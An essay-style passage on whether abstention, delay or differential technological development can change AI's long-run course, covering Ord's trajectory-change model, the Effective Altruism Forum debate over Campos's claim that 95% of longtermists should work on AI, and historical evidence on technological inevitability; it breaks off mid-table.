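# Whether abstention or differential progress can change the long-run course of AI

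## What it means to change the long-run future

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority today, because most of the people who could ever live would live then. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) names two forerunners. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their sum of wellbeing, implies that we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Nick Beckstead argued in 2013, from somewhat broader assumptions, that humanity's long-term path matters most. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney) describes the strong version of longtermism as, roughly, the thesis that impact on the far future is "the most important feature of ...". *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) uses a milder version, in which influencing the far future for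 the better is one key priority among others.

Longtermists care about artificial intelligence partly because it may become transformative, changing the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many also fear that it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. They disagree about what to do. Some hold that AI will shape the far future whatever anyone does, so nobody can stand aside. Others defend standing aside, and still others want to change the order in which technologies arrive, a strategy called differential technological development.

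All of them need some view about counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens if someone takes an action and what would have happened otherwise. This definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe the world in which the action did not happen.

### Arriving sooner and arriving somewhere else

*On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013), a doctoral thesis, draws a distinction on which much later work depends. Speeding up development moves the world along the same path faster, while a trajectory change alters the path. Beckstead illustrates the first with Thomas Edison. Without Edison, someone else would have invented the light bulb later, so his counterfactual effect was some extra years of electric light, plus whatever those years hastened in turn. Beckstead's example of a trajectory change is the US Constitution, which a particular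 group of men wrote, which could easily have been a different document, and which later generations have found hard to amend. The QWERTY keyboard is a smaller example, which outlasted the reasons for its design because everyone had learned to type on it, though Beckstead has in mind effects that last far longer.

Beckstead supports the contrast with a calculation. He assumes that humanity has at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of surviving for 100 trillion, which gives an expected future of at least 10 billion years. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then add at least 10,000 expected years, whereas he thinks people could realistically speed up technological and moral progress by decades at most. The inputs are guesses. Beckstead also concedes that the simplest assumptions behind the method imply that any chance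 of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, is better than any chance of a finitely good one, and he has no solution to this problem.

He thinks speed can still matter through its side effects. Getting through a dangerous century in 99 years might avoid a little of the risk of nuclear war, and he roughly estimates that this alone is worth 100 expected years. He is open to someone else estimating minus 100, but he thinks such side effects are unlikely to cancel out.

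Beckstead counts preventing extinction as the extreme case of a trajectory change, while *Past and future trajectory changes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term only for improvements that don't come from preventing extinction. Beckstead's wider sense suits AI better, since the same decision about AI could affect both whether humanity survives and how well it lives afterwards.

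### The future as a curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord represents humanity's future as a curve on a graph, with time on the horizontal axis and the value humanity is realising at each moment on the vertical axis. For a classical utilitarian, that value is happiness minus suffering; other theories can add knowledge, art or equality. The area under the curve from now until humanity ends is the total value of the future, and the value of an action is the area between the curve with it and the curve without it.

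The picture only works if value is roughly a quantity that we can assign to particular times and add up. Someone who judges a history by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives cannot use the picture. Ord also gives a year of happiness the same weight whenever it occurs, and he leaves aside parts of morality unrelated to value, such as absolute rules.

He then considers four idealised ways to alter the curve. An advancement shifts it to the left, so that every level of value arrives earlier by the same amount. A speed-up compresses it horizontally, so that the time saved keeps growing. A gain raises it by a fixed amount at every moment, and an enhancement raises it by a fixed proportion.

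Some invented numbers show how much these differ. Suppose humanity lasts another million years (T). Value is now 1 unit a year (v₀), averages 10 over the whole future (v̄), and is 12 at the end (vₑ), so the total is 10 million units. The formulas are Ord's approximations for small changes.

| Change | Formula if the end date stays put | Result in units | Result if the end date moves with everything else |
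|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by d = 1 year | (vₑ − v₀) × d | 11 | −1 |
| Speed-up by a factor g = 1.01 | (vₑ − v̄) × (1 − 1/g) × T | about 19,800 | about −99,000 |
| Gain of h = 0.01 units a year | h × T | 10,000 | does not arise |
| Enhancement by a factor g = 1.01 | (g − 1) × v̄ × T | 100,000 | does not arise |

A year's head start, even if kept for a million years, adds little because nearly everything happens in both futures. With the advancement, humanity skips the coming year and lives through all the later ones a year early. If something outside its control, such as the death of the sun, fixes the end date, it also gets one extra year at the end. It therefore trades a year at level 1 for a year at level 12, a gain of 11 units. That gain would be the same if the future lasted a billion years, while the enhancement would be worth a thousand times more.

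But the end date may not be fixed. If humanity is going to destroy itself with some technology it has yet to invent, then bringing all progress forward by a year brings the destruction forward too. The only effect is to lose a year at level 1, with no extra year at level 12. In a companion essay, *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord concludes that people know too little about which case they are in, and that this undermines the standard argument for faster progress. He suggests either finding out or trying to advance some kinds of progress relative to others.

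A delay is a negative advancement. In the example, delaying everything by a year lowers the total by 11 units if the end date stays fixed and raises it by 1 if the end date moves too. Both effects are tiny compared with even a small change in the odds of survival. Raising humanity's chance of surviving its present dangers from 80% to 81% increases the expected value of the future by 1.25%, as much as a 1.25% enhancement would. Ord estimates that with a million years at stake, a one-year advancement matters about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, and that the advancement might take about a year's work from everyone alive. So an argument for hurrying or delaying AI for the sake of the far future has to rest mainly on changes to the chance of survival or the quality of what comes after.

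There are exceptions. If value grew exponentially until the end, an advancement would act like an enhancement, making every later moment better by the same proportion. Ord doubts that value could grow that way for so long. An advancement might also spare humanity some of the risk in the years it skips. And real progress is never uniform, so bringing forward a defensive technology could reduce risk even where bringing forward everything at once would not.

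A change is a permanent improvement only if it would not have happened later anyway, which is hard to show. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the people who started it first probably gave humanity only an advancement. The same doubt applies to most scientific discoveries. Ord thinks an enhancement is most likely to meet this standard when lock-in is approaching, meaning a state of the world that, once reached, is very hard to change for a very long time. Better values adopted before that point might last. Preventing extinction meets the standard more easily because extinction is irreversible.

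### MacAskill's tests and the abolition of slavery

William MacAskill's book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), turns the same concerns into three tests. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) defines them exactly for a feature of the world and an event that helped bring it about. Persistence is how long the feature lasts, given the event. Contingency is the share of that time that depends on the event: 1 if the feature would never have existed otherwise, 0 if it would have lasted just as long. Significance is the average value the feature contributes per unit of time during the extra time the event adds. The product of the three is the change in value that the event made.

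In the paper's example, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. Without the event, it is present only in the second and third periods; with the event, it is present in all four. Persistence is 4, contingency is a half, and significance is 4.5, the average of 1 and 8. Their product is 9, the same as the sum of the contributions from the two added periods.

MacAskill's main historical case is the British movement against slavery. A small group of activists in London began campaigning against the slave trade in the late 1780s. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, and the Royal Navy then suppressed slave trading by other nations. Few would dispute the significance of this change. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown notes that the movement arose when the trade was at its height.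 The change also seems to have persisted so far. Slavery is now illegal everywhere, though it continues illegally, and nobody argues for restoring it. But that record covers only about two centuries, so we can only guess whether the change will last for thousands of years.

Historians have debated whether the abolition of slavery was contingent. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, traces the debate to Eric Williams, who argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were on the rise. Research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits. MacAskill shares the now common scholarly view that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. He relies heavily on Brown, who argues that the American Revolution created the conditions for the antislavery movement. Brown also thinks that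 slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century and that no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or force.

This is limited support, because the ban might have come later without the abolitionists. Suppose the ban of 1833 lasts a thousand years. If the same ban would have come in 1933 without them, contingency is 0.1 and their campaign accounts for a hundred years of freedom. If no ban would ever have come, contingency is 1 and the campaign accounts for the full thousand. Brown's evidence fits the lower figure at least as well as the higher one, and he says he is not calling today's consensus against slavery "unlikely or highly contingent". Ending slavery a century earlier is an immense good, but in Ord's terms it would be closer to an advancement than to an enhancement.

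It is also unclear who deserves credit for ending slavery. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) objects that MacAskill credits moral change and leaves out revolution, war and the buying off of slaveowners, so slave revolts matter mainly for their effect on opinion. If that objection is right, anyone estimating what the pamphleteers achieved has to hold the Haitian revolution fixed, and nobody knows how to do that precisely. Brown is wary of such exercises. He thinks that if Thomas Clarkson, the campaign's most important figure in England, had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one.

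### What people mean by abstention

Abolition also helps clarify the word "abstention", which causes trouble in arguments about AI. Many Britons practiced personal abstention when they stopped buying sugar that slaves had grown. The counterpart today is a person or company declining to work on AI or help build it. How much that changes depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else does the work instead.

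Parliament's 1807 act was different in kind because it bound every British trader at once. With AI, collective restraint means that a society, or all the leading developers, delay the technology or leave it unbuilt. Individual abstention and collective restraint need not go together. An engineer can resign from an AI company and still oppose a moratorium, and a minister can favour a moratorium while funding AI research until other countries agree to one.

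A person may also hold back out of cluelessness, which means they can't tell whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad. They don't necessarily object to AI, and the same doubt that keeps them from building it may also keep them from campaigning against it.

Abstaining is different from having no opinion, because abstention is a matter of conduct. People often abstain because they have a strong opinion, as the sugar boycotters did. It is just as common to hold an opinion without acting on it. Brown stresses that antislavery feeling was widespread in Britain long before many people acted on it. And someone with no view about AI may spend a career building it.

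### AI in late 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year earlier the figure was under ten minutes. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and at least 700 million people were using such systems every week. Performance was uneven, and systems that could answer expert-level science questions still struggled to count the objects in a picture. These findings are eight months old as of October 2026, and the length of task had more than tripled in a year, so half an hour is best read as a minimum. According to the report, progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, for lack of data or energy for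 instance, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

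## The argument that no longtermist can be neutral about AI

In August 2022 Campos and Ace, in *Longtermists Should Work on AI*, argued that almost every longtermist who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI. The ideas are Siméon Campos's, and Amber Dawn Ace wrote them up for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can with their careers and money. Dozens of comments followed, and Campos replied to many of them. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

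1. AI bears on both of the things that matter most for the far future: whether humanity survives, and how fast the things it values grow.
2. The outcome will probably be either extremely good or extremely bad.
3. No other cause has such large upsides and downsides.
4. So nearly all longtermists who put impact first should work on AI.

Campos clarified in the comments that by "nearly all" he meant at least 95%, and probably closer to 99%, if people had no preferences about their work. He doesn't object to people staying out of AI for personal reasons, as long as they don't convince themselves that their own work does the most good. He also counts opposition as work on AI. He thinks someone who believes that nobody can align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning get it to pursue the goals its makers intend, should try to stop it.

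### Reach, influence and priority

The claim that no longtermist can be neutral about AI could mean that AI will affect everything a longtermist cares about, that a person's actions affect how AI turns out, or that working on AI is the best use of that person's effort.

Campos's premises about survival, growth and extreme outcomes support his claim about reach. To support priority, he offers the premise that no other cause compares, but he mostly compares how much is at stake, not how much a person's effort would change. None of the premises is about influence. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth that nobody could deflect, it would affect everything anyone cares about, but a career in asteroid deflection would be pointless. AI differs from the asteroid because people are building it, but it doesn't follow that a given person can change how they build it.

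A commenter called jooke similarly argued that it is a much weaker claim to say AI could radically change a cause than to say working on AI is the best way to tackle it. Campos answered that, to a first approximation, a person's impact on any cause is their impact on AI. That may be a good rule for someone who has some impact on AI, but it can't help someone who would have none choose between jobs, because it rates every job the same, including one in AI.

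Max Daniel, another effective altruist, kept these questions apart in a note on his own views. He put about 20% on transformative AI arriving this century, and about 40% on it being the best way to influence the long-term future if it did. He was also less confident than the typical longtermist that anyone can yet foresee a specific way to make AI go better. Even so, he counted work on AI among the few best bets available. The 20% now looks low, given how far AI has come. It's less clear how to revise the 40%, because a bigger and more capable AI industry might be easier or harder for an outsider to steer.

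### Survival, growth and the outcomes in between

Growth is the weaker half of the first premise. Campos compares the growth rate of wealth or happiness to the reproduction number of covid, where small differences had huge effects on how many people eventually caught it. But an epidemic runs out of people to infect, and growth may reach a limit too. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase in wealth takes about 349 years, and at 3% it takes about 234. If a thousandfold increase is the limit, the faster-growing world reaches it 115 years earlier, and then the slower one catches up. This is close to what Ord calls an advancement. Unless growth can continue for as long as humanity lasts, Campos's argument has to rest on survival and on how good the world is afterwards.

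The premise that the outcome will be extreme is also open to doubt. Campos lists three possibilities for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It could have the wrong goals and kill everyone, have different goals from ours but be benign, or share our goals and help us. The benign case could be anywhere between wonderful and mediocre. Karl von Wendt, a commenter, denied that it was possible, because even a slight difference in goals would grow over time. If he is right, the premise is stronger. Campos defended the benign case, suggesting that an AI might work out for itself what is good.

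MathiasKB, another commenter, thought the list left out some possibilities. Intelligence might level off not far above the human level, superintelligence in one field might not carry over to others, or people might first build computer emulations of human brains, which would change the world before superintelligence did. Campos replied that even a roughly human-level AI could work very fast and run as many copies, and that models trained on text had already adapted to images with little extra training. He put the chance of emulations coming first at between 0.1% and 1%. Developments since 2022 support him on whether ability carries over between fields, because general-purpose systems now do well at both programming and mathematics.

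That is good evidence for reach but little evidence that the result must be wonderful or terrible. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would see the end of human life, a return to barbarism, or a single world government with a monopoly on the major weapons. He had good reason to fear nuclear weapons, but none of the three happened. AI may still produce the all-or-nothing outcome Russell expected from the bomb, or it may arrive unevenly over decades, with different effects in different countries and industries.

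MathiasKB made the broader complaint that Campos's model is untested. He said engineers can barely design a bicycle that works first time, so he doubted that anyone could get a theory of superintelligence right without feedback. He expected the biggest influence on the future to be something that today's models leave out. Campos replied that uncertainty is no reason to stop estimating expected value, and that 5% of longtermists would be enough to explore everything else. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to wait for better models, but it doesn't explain why the figure should be 5% and not 40%, since the 5% comes from the same untested model.

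### Whether any other risk compares

Campos named biological risk as the point most likely to change his mind. In *The Precipice*, Ord considered AI about three times as likely as biological risks to cause an existential catastrophe, and a three-to-one ratio is a poor basis for sending 95% of people into AI. Campos therefore argued that Ord had put the biological risk far too high. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, should help to catch a virus that spreads unnoticed. A virus that infected everyone and killed 99% of them would still leave more than 70 million people, and Campos relied on an estimate that about 1,000 survivors could be enough for the species to continue.

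Campos challenged his critics to tell a story, with probabilities, in which a pandemic or a nuclear war kills everybody. Ben Stewart pointed out that publishing a detailed story about a pandemic could help someone carry it out. Campos advised against sharing such stories even in private, noting that if ten people each have a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is only 60%. But if these stories shouldn't be shared, the people who know most about biological weapons can't meet his challenge, and the lack of a public story is weak evidence that no story exists.

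Gideon Futerman objected that Campos had considered only extinction and left out permanent collapse. Another commenter, Arepo, suggested counting a collapse as a tenth as bad as extinction if humanity has a 90% chance of recovering fully. Campos applied this to his own estimate that the risk from AI is 10% or more. For biological risk to reach a twentieth of that, or 0.5%, the chance of a collapse from biological causes by the end of the century would have to be 5%. He concluded that his 95% figure holds if the chance is lower.

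The calculation depends heavily on the chance of recovery. If it were 50% instead of 90%, a 1% chance of collapse would be enough. Campos argued that people are adaptable and could reuse materials from the ruins, and that it would be surprising if there were only one route to an advanced civilisation. He also admitted that he hadn't thought about it very hard and could change his mind quickly.

He also argued from timing. He thought AI would probably arrive before 2030, and that viruses able to kill 90% of people would come in the second half of the century. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives some support for working on the earlier danger. It argues that, all else being equal, people should prefer to work on risks that might come early, because more people will work on the later ones when the time comes. But all else may not be equal. David Mears imagined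 someone who puts biological risk at 10% every century, and AI risk at 5% this century and 10% in every later one. This person believes that AGI is possible, but should still work on biological risk if both are equally tractable.

Early arrival could also leave less room to change anything. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, recommends weighting the probability of each arrival date by how much a given strategy would achieve if AI arrived then. Suppose AI is twice as likely to arrive in 2030 as in 2045, but a project started now would achieve three times as much if it arrives in 2045. Most of the project's expected value then comes from the 2045 case.

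Some commenters argued that work in other fields affects AI indirectly. Matt Sharp thought nuclear policy could affect how AI goes, because a nuclear-armed state that believes a rival is about to deploy AGI might attack, or threaten to attack, to prevent it. Campos agreed, but said that someone looking for the best way to influence AI would rarely end up in nuclear policy. He is probably right about a student choosing a first career, but this does little to answer Tom Shlomi's suggestion that someone already very well suited to nuclear work might reduce existential risk more by staying there than by moving to AI.

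### What the 95 percent figure requires

Futerman also complained that Campos had considered only how important AI is. Effective altruists usually look at two other factors as well. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written by a careers-advice organisation, defines all three so that they multiply to give the good that one extra person does:

- Scale, or importance, is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem.
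- Solvability, or tractability, is the fraction of the remaining problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the effort on it.
- Neglectedness is how little effort goes into the problem already, and so how large a percentage increase one more person represents.

Futerman used invented numbers to show that working on the more likely risk can do less good. If AI risk is 100 times more likely than biological risk but 10,000 times less tractable, and both are equally neglected, then one extra person working on AI does 100 × 1/10,000 = 1/100 as much good as one working on biological risk.

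The example proves that scale alone can't settle the matter, though its numbers are extreme. In the solvability table that 80,000 Hours uses, doubling the effort on a problem would solve between 0.01% and 100% of it. Those two figures differ by a factor of exactly 10,000, so Futerman's two causes would have to sit at opposite ends of the table.

Thomas Kwa replied in the same thread that such large differences in tractability are rare. If doubling the effort solves 10% of a typical problem, one doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable, which hardly ever happens. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, a thousandfold increase in effort, to solve the same 10%. Most problems worth considering fall between these two, so their tractability varies by a factor of about 100. The main exceptions are problems that nobody has any plan for solving,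 and some alignment researchers fear that theirs is one of them.

Campos accepted the form of Futerman's argument. He said that cancelling AI's advantage would take a tractability gap of at least a factor of 100 to 1,000, which he thought unlikely. But that is the gap needed for another cause to match AI, and a much smaller gap is enough for the 95% figure to fail.

In an essay on areas of research, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that returns often diminish roughly logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of effort achieves about the same amount. He assumes that a field contains many separate problems, with difficulties spread over several orders of magnitude and no strong link between how hard a problem is and how much good solving it does. About as many problems then take ten to a hundred units of effort as take a hundred to a thousand. Solving either group does about the same amount of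 good, but the second takes ten times the work.

With logarithmic returns, the value of one more person in a cause is proportional to its scale times its tractability, divided by the number of people already there. A community does best when one more person would add the same amount in either cause, which happens when

people on AI ÷ people on the other cause = (ratio of scales) × (ratio of tractabilities).

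For 95% to be correct, the product on the right has to be 19, and for 99% it has to be 99. The table gives the greatest tractability the other cause can have, as a multiple of AI's.

| AI's scale, as a multiple of the other cause's | For AI to be at least as good, with equal numbers in both | For 95% to work on AI | For 99% to work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.3 | 1.01 |
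| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 | 10 |

If AI is 100 times larger in scale, the 95% figure fails once the other cause is more than about five times as tractable, which is well within the range Kwa considers normal. For 99%, the two have to be almost equally tractable. With Ord's ratio of three to one, AI would have to be about six times more tractable than biological risk to justify even 95%.

Campos said that his calculation assumed linear returns for the first few thousand people. With linear returns, everyone should work on the better cause, whether its advantage is 1% or 20 to 1, so he needs diminishing returns to recommend 95% rather than 100%. He also rejected what effective altruists call the portfolio approach, in which people spread their effort because they aren't sure which cause is most important, and compared the choice to giving only to the most cost-effective charity. But putting 95%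 on one cause and 5% on the rest is still a portfolio, so the disagreement is about how much each cause should get.

The formula covers everyone who works on either cause, not only longtermists. Suppose there are 1,000 longtermists, the right ratio is 19 people on AI to 1 on the other cause, and 500 outsiders already work on the other cause. Of all 1,500 people, 75 should work on the other cause. It already has 500, so every longtermist should choose AI. If the 500 outsiders work on AI instead, 75 of the longtermists should choose the other cause. Campos's percentage could therefore have been right in 2022 and become wrong as other people took up AI safety, even if the risk didn't change.

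Logarithmic returns may be a poor model of AI safety. Cotton-Barratt expects the approximation to break down near the beginning and end of a field, and he excludes fields in which some discoveries matter far more than others. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that neglectedness is a bad guide where progress does little good until the work is complete, as might be the case with alignment.

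*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* adds that the less certain people are about how much effort a problem needs, the less likely it is that a little more effort will determine whether it gets solved. If alignment takes between a thousand and a million years of work, with each order of magnitude equally likely, then going from one thousand years of work to two thousand gives a 10% chance of success. If the upper limit is a billion years, the chance falls to 5%.

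Personal fit can matter more than any of this. According to 80,000 Hours, the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. Someone who would be 30 times as effective in another field as in AI should stay in that field even if AI is otherwise 19 times better. Campos thought such cases were rare because AI needs so many kinds of people, including fundraisers, politicians, psychologists, executive assistants and novelists. Stefan Schubert answered that many of these jobs are not about AI, even if people can use them to reduce AI risk, and Campos agreed. A broader definition of AI work makes it easier to include 95% of people, but is less useful to them in deciding what to do differently.

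### Whether other causes keep their value

Some people use a different argument to reach a conclusion like Campos's. They think transformative AI will arrive so soon that work on anything else is useless, and they give three reasons: aligned AI will solve the other problems; misaligned AI will kill everyone, so the other problems won't matter; or AI will change the world so much that today's plans will be obsolete, so it's better to save money and wait.

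The hope that AI will solve everything is most reasonable where the obstacle is scientific. AI may well design a better malaria drug, and no industry would use AI to protect the parasite. Factory farming is a harder problem. An AI could invent cheap cultured meat, but companies would still have to build the plants and persuade customers to eat it, while meat producers used AI to make their own farms more efficient. An AI that faithfully did what most people want today might not object to factory farming. Even where AI eventually solves a problem, charities can prevent suffering before then.

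The risk that AI will kill everyone reduces the value of other work less than it might seem to. If the chance is 10%, a global health project whose benefits all come after the danger has passed keeps about 90% of its expected value. People who worry about nuclear war don't usually conclude that all other work is pointless. Organisations that stop work while they wait lose their expertise, and much of today's AI safety research could become obsolete for the same reason as other work.

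So the answer varies from project to project, depending on whether the obstacles are scientific, cultural, political or economic, whether AI can deal with them, whether opponents will have the same AI, and whether the benefits will come in time. A critic can accept this and still think AI is so important that it outweighs the rest. That is Campos's original argument, and assessing it requires the same comparison of tractability.

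A milder proposal is that AI cuts the value of other causes by a fixed fraction, perhaps half. Hayley Clatterbuck, who co-wrote an analysis of the question, rejected this too, because AI can also make a problem worse or raise the stakes of current decisions. For example, controls on the ingredients of biological weapons do limited good while few people know how to make the weapons, but they become more valuable if AI spreads that knowledge. Even if a project does lose half its value, a donor should switch to AI only if the project was originally less than twice as good as the best AI project.

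*Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, from January 2025, asks people in every cause to plan for transformative AI, but denies that they should all work on AI safety. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* favours moving more people into newer areas, on the grounds that they would generally do more good there than in standard technical and governance work on AI safety. If that is right, even "work on AI" is too broad a category to guide a career choice.

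Funding is also changing the comparison. In 2026, *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* described funders preparing for a surge of donations after the AI company Anthropic goes public. Most of the money would probably go to AI safety, but the rest might still double funding for animal welfare or global health. Under logarithmic returns, if funding for AI safety grew tenfold while another cause's doubled, the value of an extra dollar for AI safety relative to the other cause would fall to a fifth of what it was.

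The reach thesis holds up. AI will probably affect most of what longtermists care about, so planning for the long run as though AI didn't exist is a mistake. (Some, as in *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, would add that a future without AI is a loss too.) The priority thesis holds for many individuals, including some who would be good at the work and have no comparable opportunity elsewhere, but Campos's evidence doesn't show that it holds for 95% of longtermists. He hardly argued for the influence thesis. Someone who believes that AI will turn out the same whatever anyone does could accept everything he said about the stakes and still choose to work on malaria.

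## Whether advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a careful version of the claim that powerful technologies are bound to arrive, called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, where "possible" means allowed by the laws of physics and the available materials. Bostrom also gives a milder version, in which people obtain most of these capabilities in the long run.

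Bostrom argues that neglecting a technology only postpones it. Progress in other fields may open an indirect route to the same capability, or it may improve instruments and understanding so much that developing the technology takes very little effort. If every government stopped AI research but let the rest of computing continue, chips would probably keep getting cheaper, and smaller and smaller groups could afford to restart the research.

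He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a capability that they could develop, even though other scientific research continues. Someone could also accept the conjecture but think that all research will one day stop, in which case no prediction follows from it.

Whether a permanent gap is realistic depends on how the chance of development changes over time. Suppose the world bans a technology, and the chance that somebody develops it anyway starts at 0.1% a year. If that chance stays constant, the probability that somebody has developed it is about 63% after a thousand years and more than 99.99% after ten thousand. If the yearly chance halves every century, because the ban becomes a habit, the probability that anyone ever develops the technology is only about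 18%. Bostrom's point about easier routes is a reason to expect the yearly chance to rise instead. But he defines technology broadly enough to include institutions and procedures, so his conjecture also implies that people will eventually get better at enforcing bans, if that is possible.

Because the conjecture is only about what happens "eventually", it is as consistent with advanced AI in 2030 as in 2530, and Bostrom accepts that funding one field rather than another can bring some capabilities forward. It is also consistent with any order of arrival, so methods for controlling AI could come before or after the AI they are meant to control. The conjecture doesn't specify who will develop a capability first or what kind of machine will provide it. People could automate most intellectual work with today's neural networks or with something nobody has thought of yet. They might also obtain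 a capability and then not use it.

Bostrom thinks the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, laws and culture, people's choices, and chance. If Ord is right that a uniform delay changes little, these factors matter more to longtermists than the date of arrival. So someone can accept the whole conjecture and still believe that people will decide most of what matters about AI.

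### Determinism and momentum

Technological determinism, in its strongest form, holds that technology develops according to its own logic and society has to adapt. Bostrom says that one can think technology important without accepting a strong form of determinism. He suggests that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or there might be only a slow trickle of inventions.

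Scholars who study technology mostly reject hard determinism and think people and institutions shape the technologies they get. The historian G. Pascal Zachary complains in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) that this view has had almost no effect on how public figures talk about AI. His main example is an October 2025 video lecture in which the US senator Bernie Sanders treats AI as a force that is coming and asks how people should respond, for instance with a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the rich. Zachary objects that Sanders leaves the design of AI to others and argues only about the "guardrails". He also blames the scholars, recalling the political theorist Langdon Winner's criticism some 25 years ago that their theories were useful for reconstructing past choices but of little help with choices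 still to be made.

The historian Thomas Hughes proposed a middle position called technological momentum. Society can shape a young technology fairly easily, but as the technology grows, it acquires factories, trained staff, investors and customers who depend on it, and it then shapes society more than society shapes it. One of his cases was the German chemical industry. Engineers at BASF learned to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen at high pressure, then looked for other uses for their skills and equipment, and moved on to methanol and synthetic petrol. The petrol cost too much to compete with crude oil. In 1933 IG Farben, the combine BASF had joined, made a deal in which the Nazi government guaranteed a price for the petrol. Hughes argued that the company's commitment to the technology helped push it into the deal.

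If Hughes is right, whether a technology is inevitable can change during its life. Advanced AI was much easier to leave unbuilt in 1990 than in 2026, after companies have built the data centres and many thousands of people have staked their careers on it. But a technology with momentum can still be stopped. Germany got about a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010 and then closed every nuclear plant.

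### What simultaneous invention proves

People often invent the same thing at about the same time, and this is the main empirical evidence for inevitability. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 such cases. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes two of them: five men each claimed to be the sole inventor of the steamboat, and at least six claimed to be the first to run a railway on electricity. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent only a few hours ahead of Elisha Gray, as the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts. Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* cites two historians who counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison.

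These cases are good evidence that few inventions depend on one inventor, but weaker evidence that inventions in general are bound to happen. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of examples shows only that independent discovery is possible, because nobody compiling such lists counts all the ideas that had a single discoverer. Kelly concedes that a convincing proof would require running history more than once.

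Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for better evidence in citation data. They took 12,564 influential papers published between 1900 and 2020 that had displaced an older paper, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They counted papers that had displaced the same older paper as multiple discoveries. James Watson and Francis Crick's double helix, for example, displaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's mistaken triple helix, which Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling had independently rejected. Most problems had few rival solutions, and a few had very many. Three other datasets had the same pattern, and they concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions.

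That goes further than the data, because two papers can displace the same ancestor without making the same discovery. The researchers found that the new paper and the one it displaced shared a field in 62% of cases, against 1.5% by chance, but a field can be as broad as molecular biology. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) has a similar problem. In it, 64 of 80 annotated papers counted as simultaneous discoveries, but 30 of them were cases of the same authors spreading one finding over several publications. All these datasets also include only discoveries that somebody made, so they leave out any that was possible in 1950 but still hasn't been made.

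The sociologist Robert Merton stated the conditions more carefully in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He thought discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Both conditions matter, because knowledge and tools can go unused for a long time. A post on (Roughly) Daily quotes the writer Brian Potter on the maser, the forerunner of the laser, whose scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

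AI in 2026 meets both of Merton's conditions, so if one company stopped, others would very probably make the same advances before long. It's much less clear what would happen if they all stopped. Collective restraint works by taking researchers' attention off the problem, and a list of inventions that many people were racing to make doesn't show how long an invention would take if nobody were trying.

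### Technologies that people delayed or gave up

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveyed technologies that looked attractive but that people delayed or did not build, and sorted the delays by their apparent cause.

| Apparent cause of delay | Maas's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed an easy improvement | Weavers got the flying shuttle in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving |
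| Inventors and investors were unsure of the law | England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them |
| Local culture favoured something else | American drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine than electric ones |
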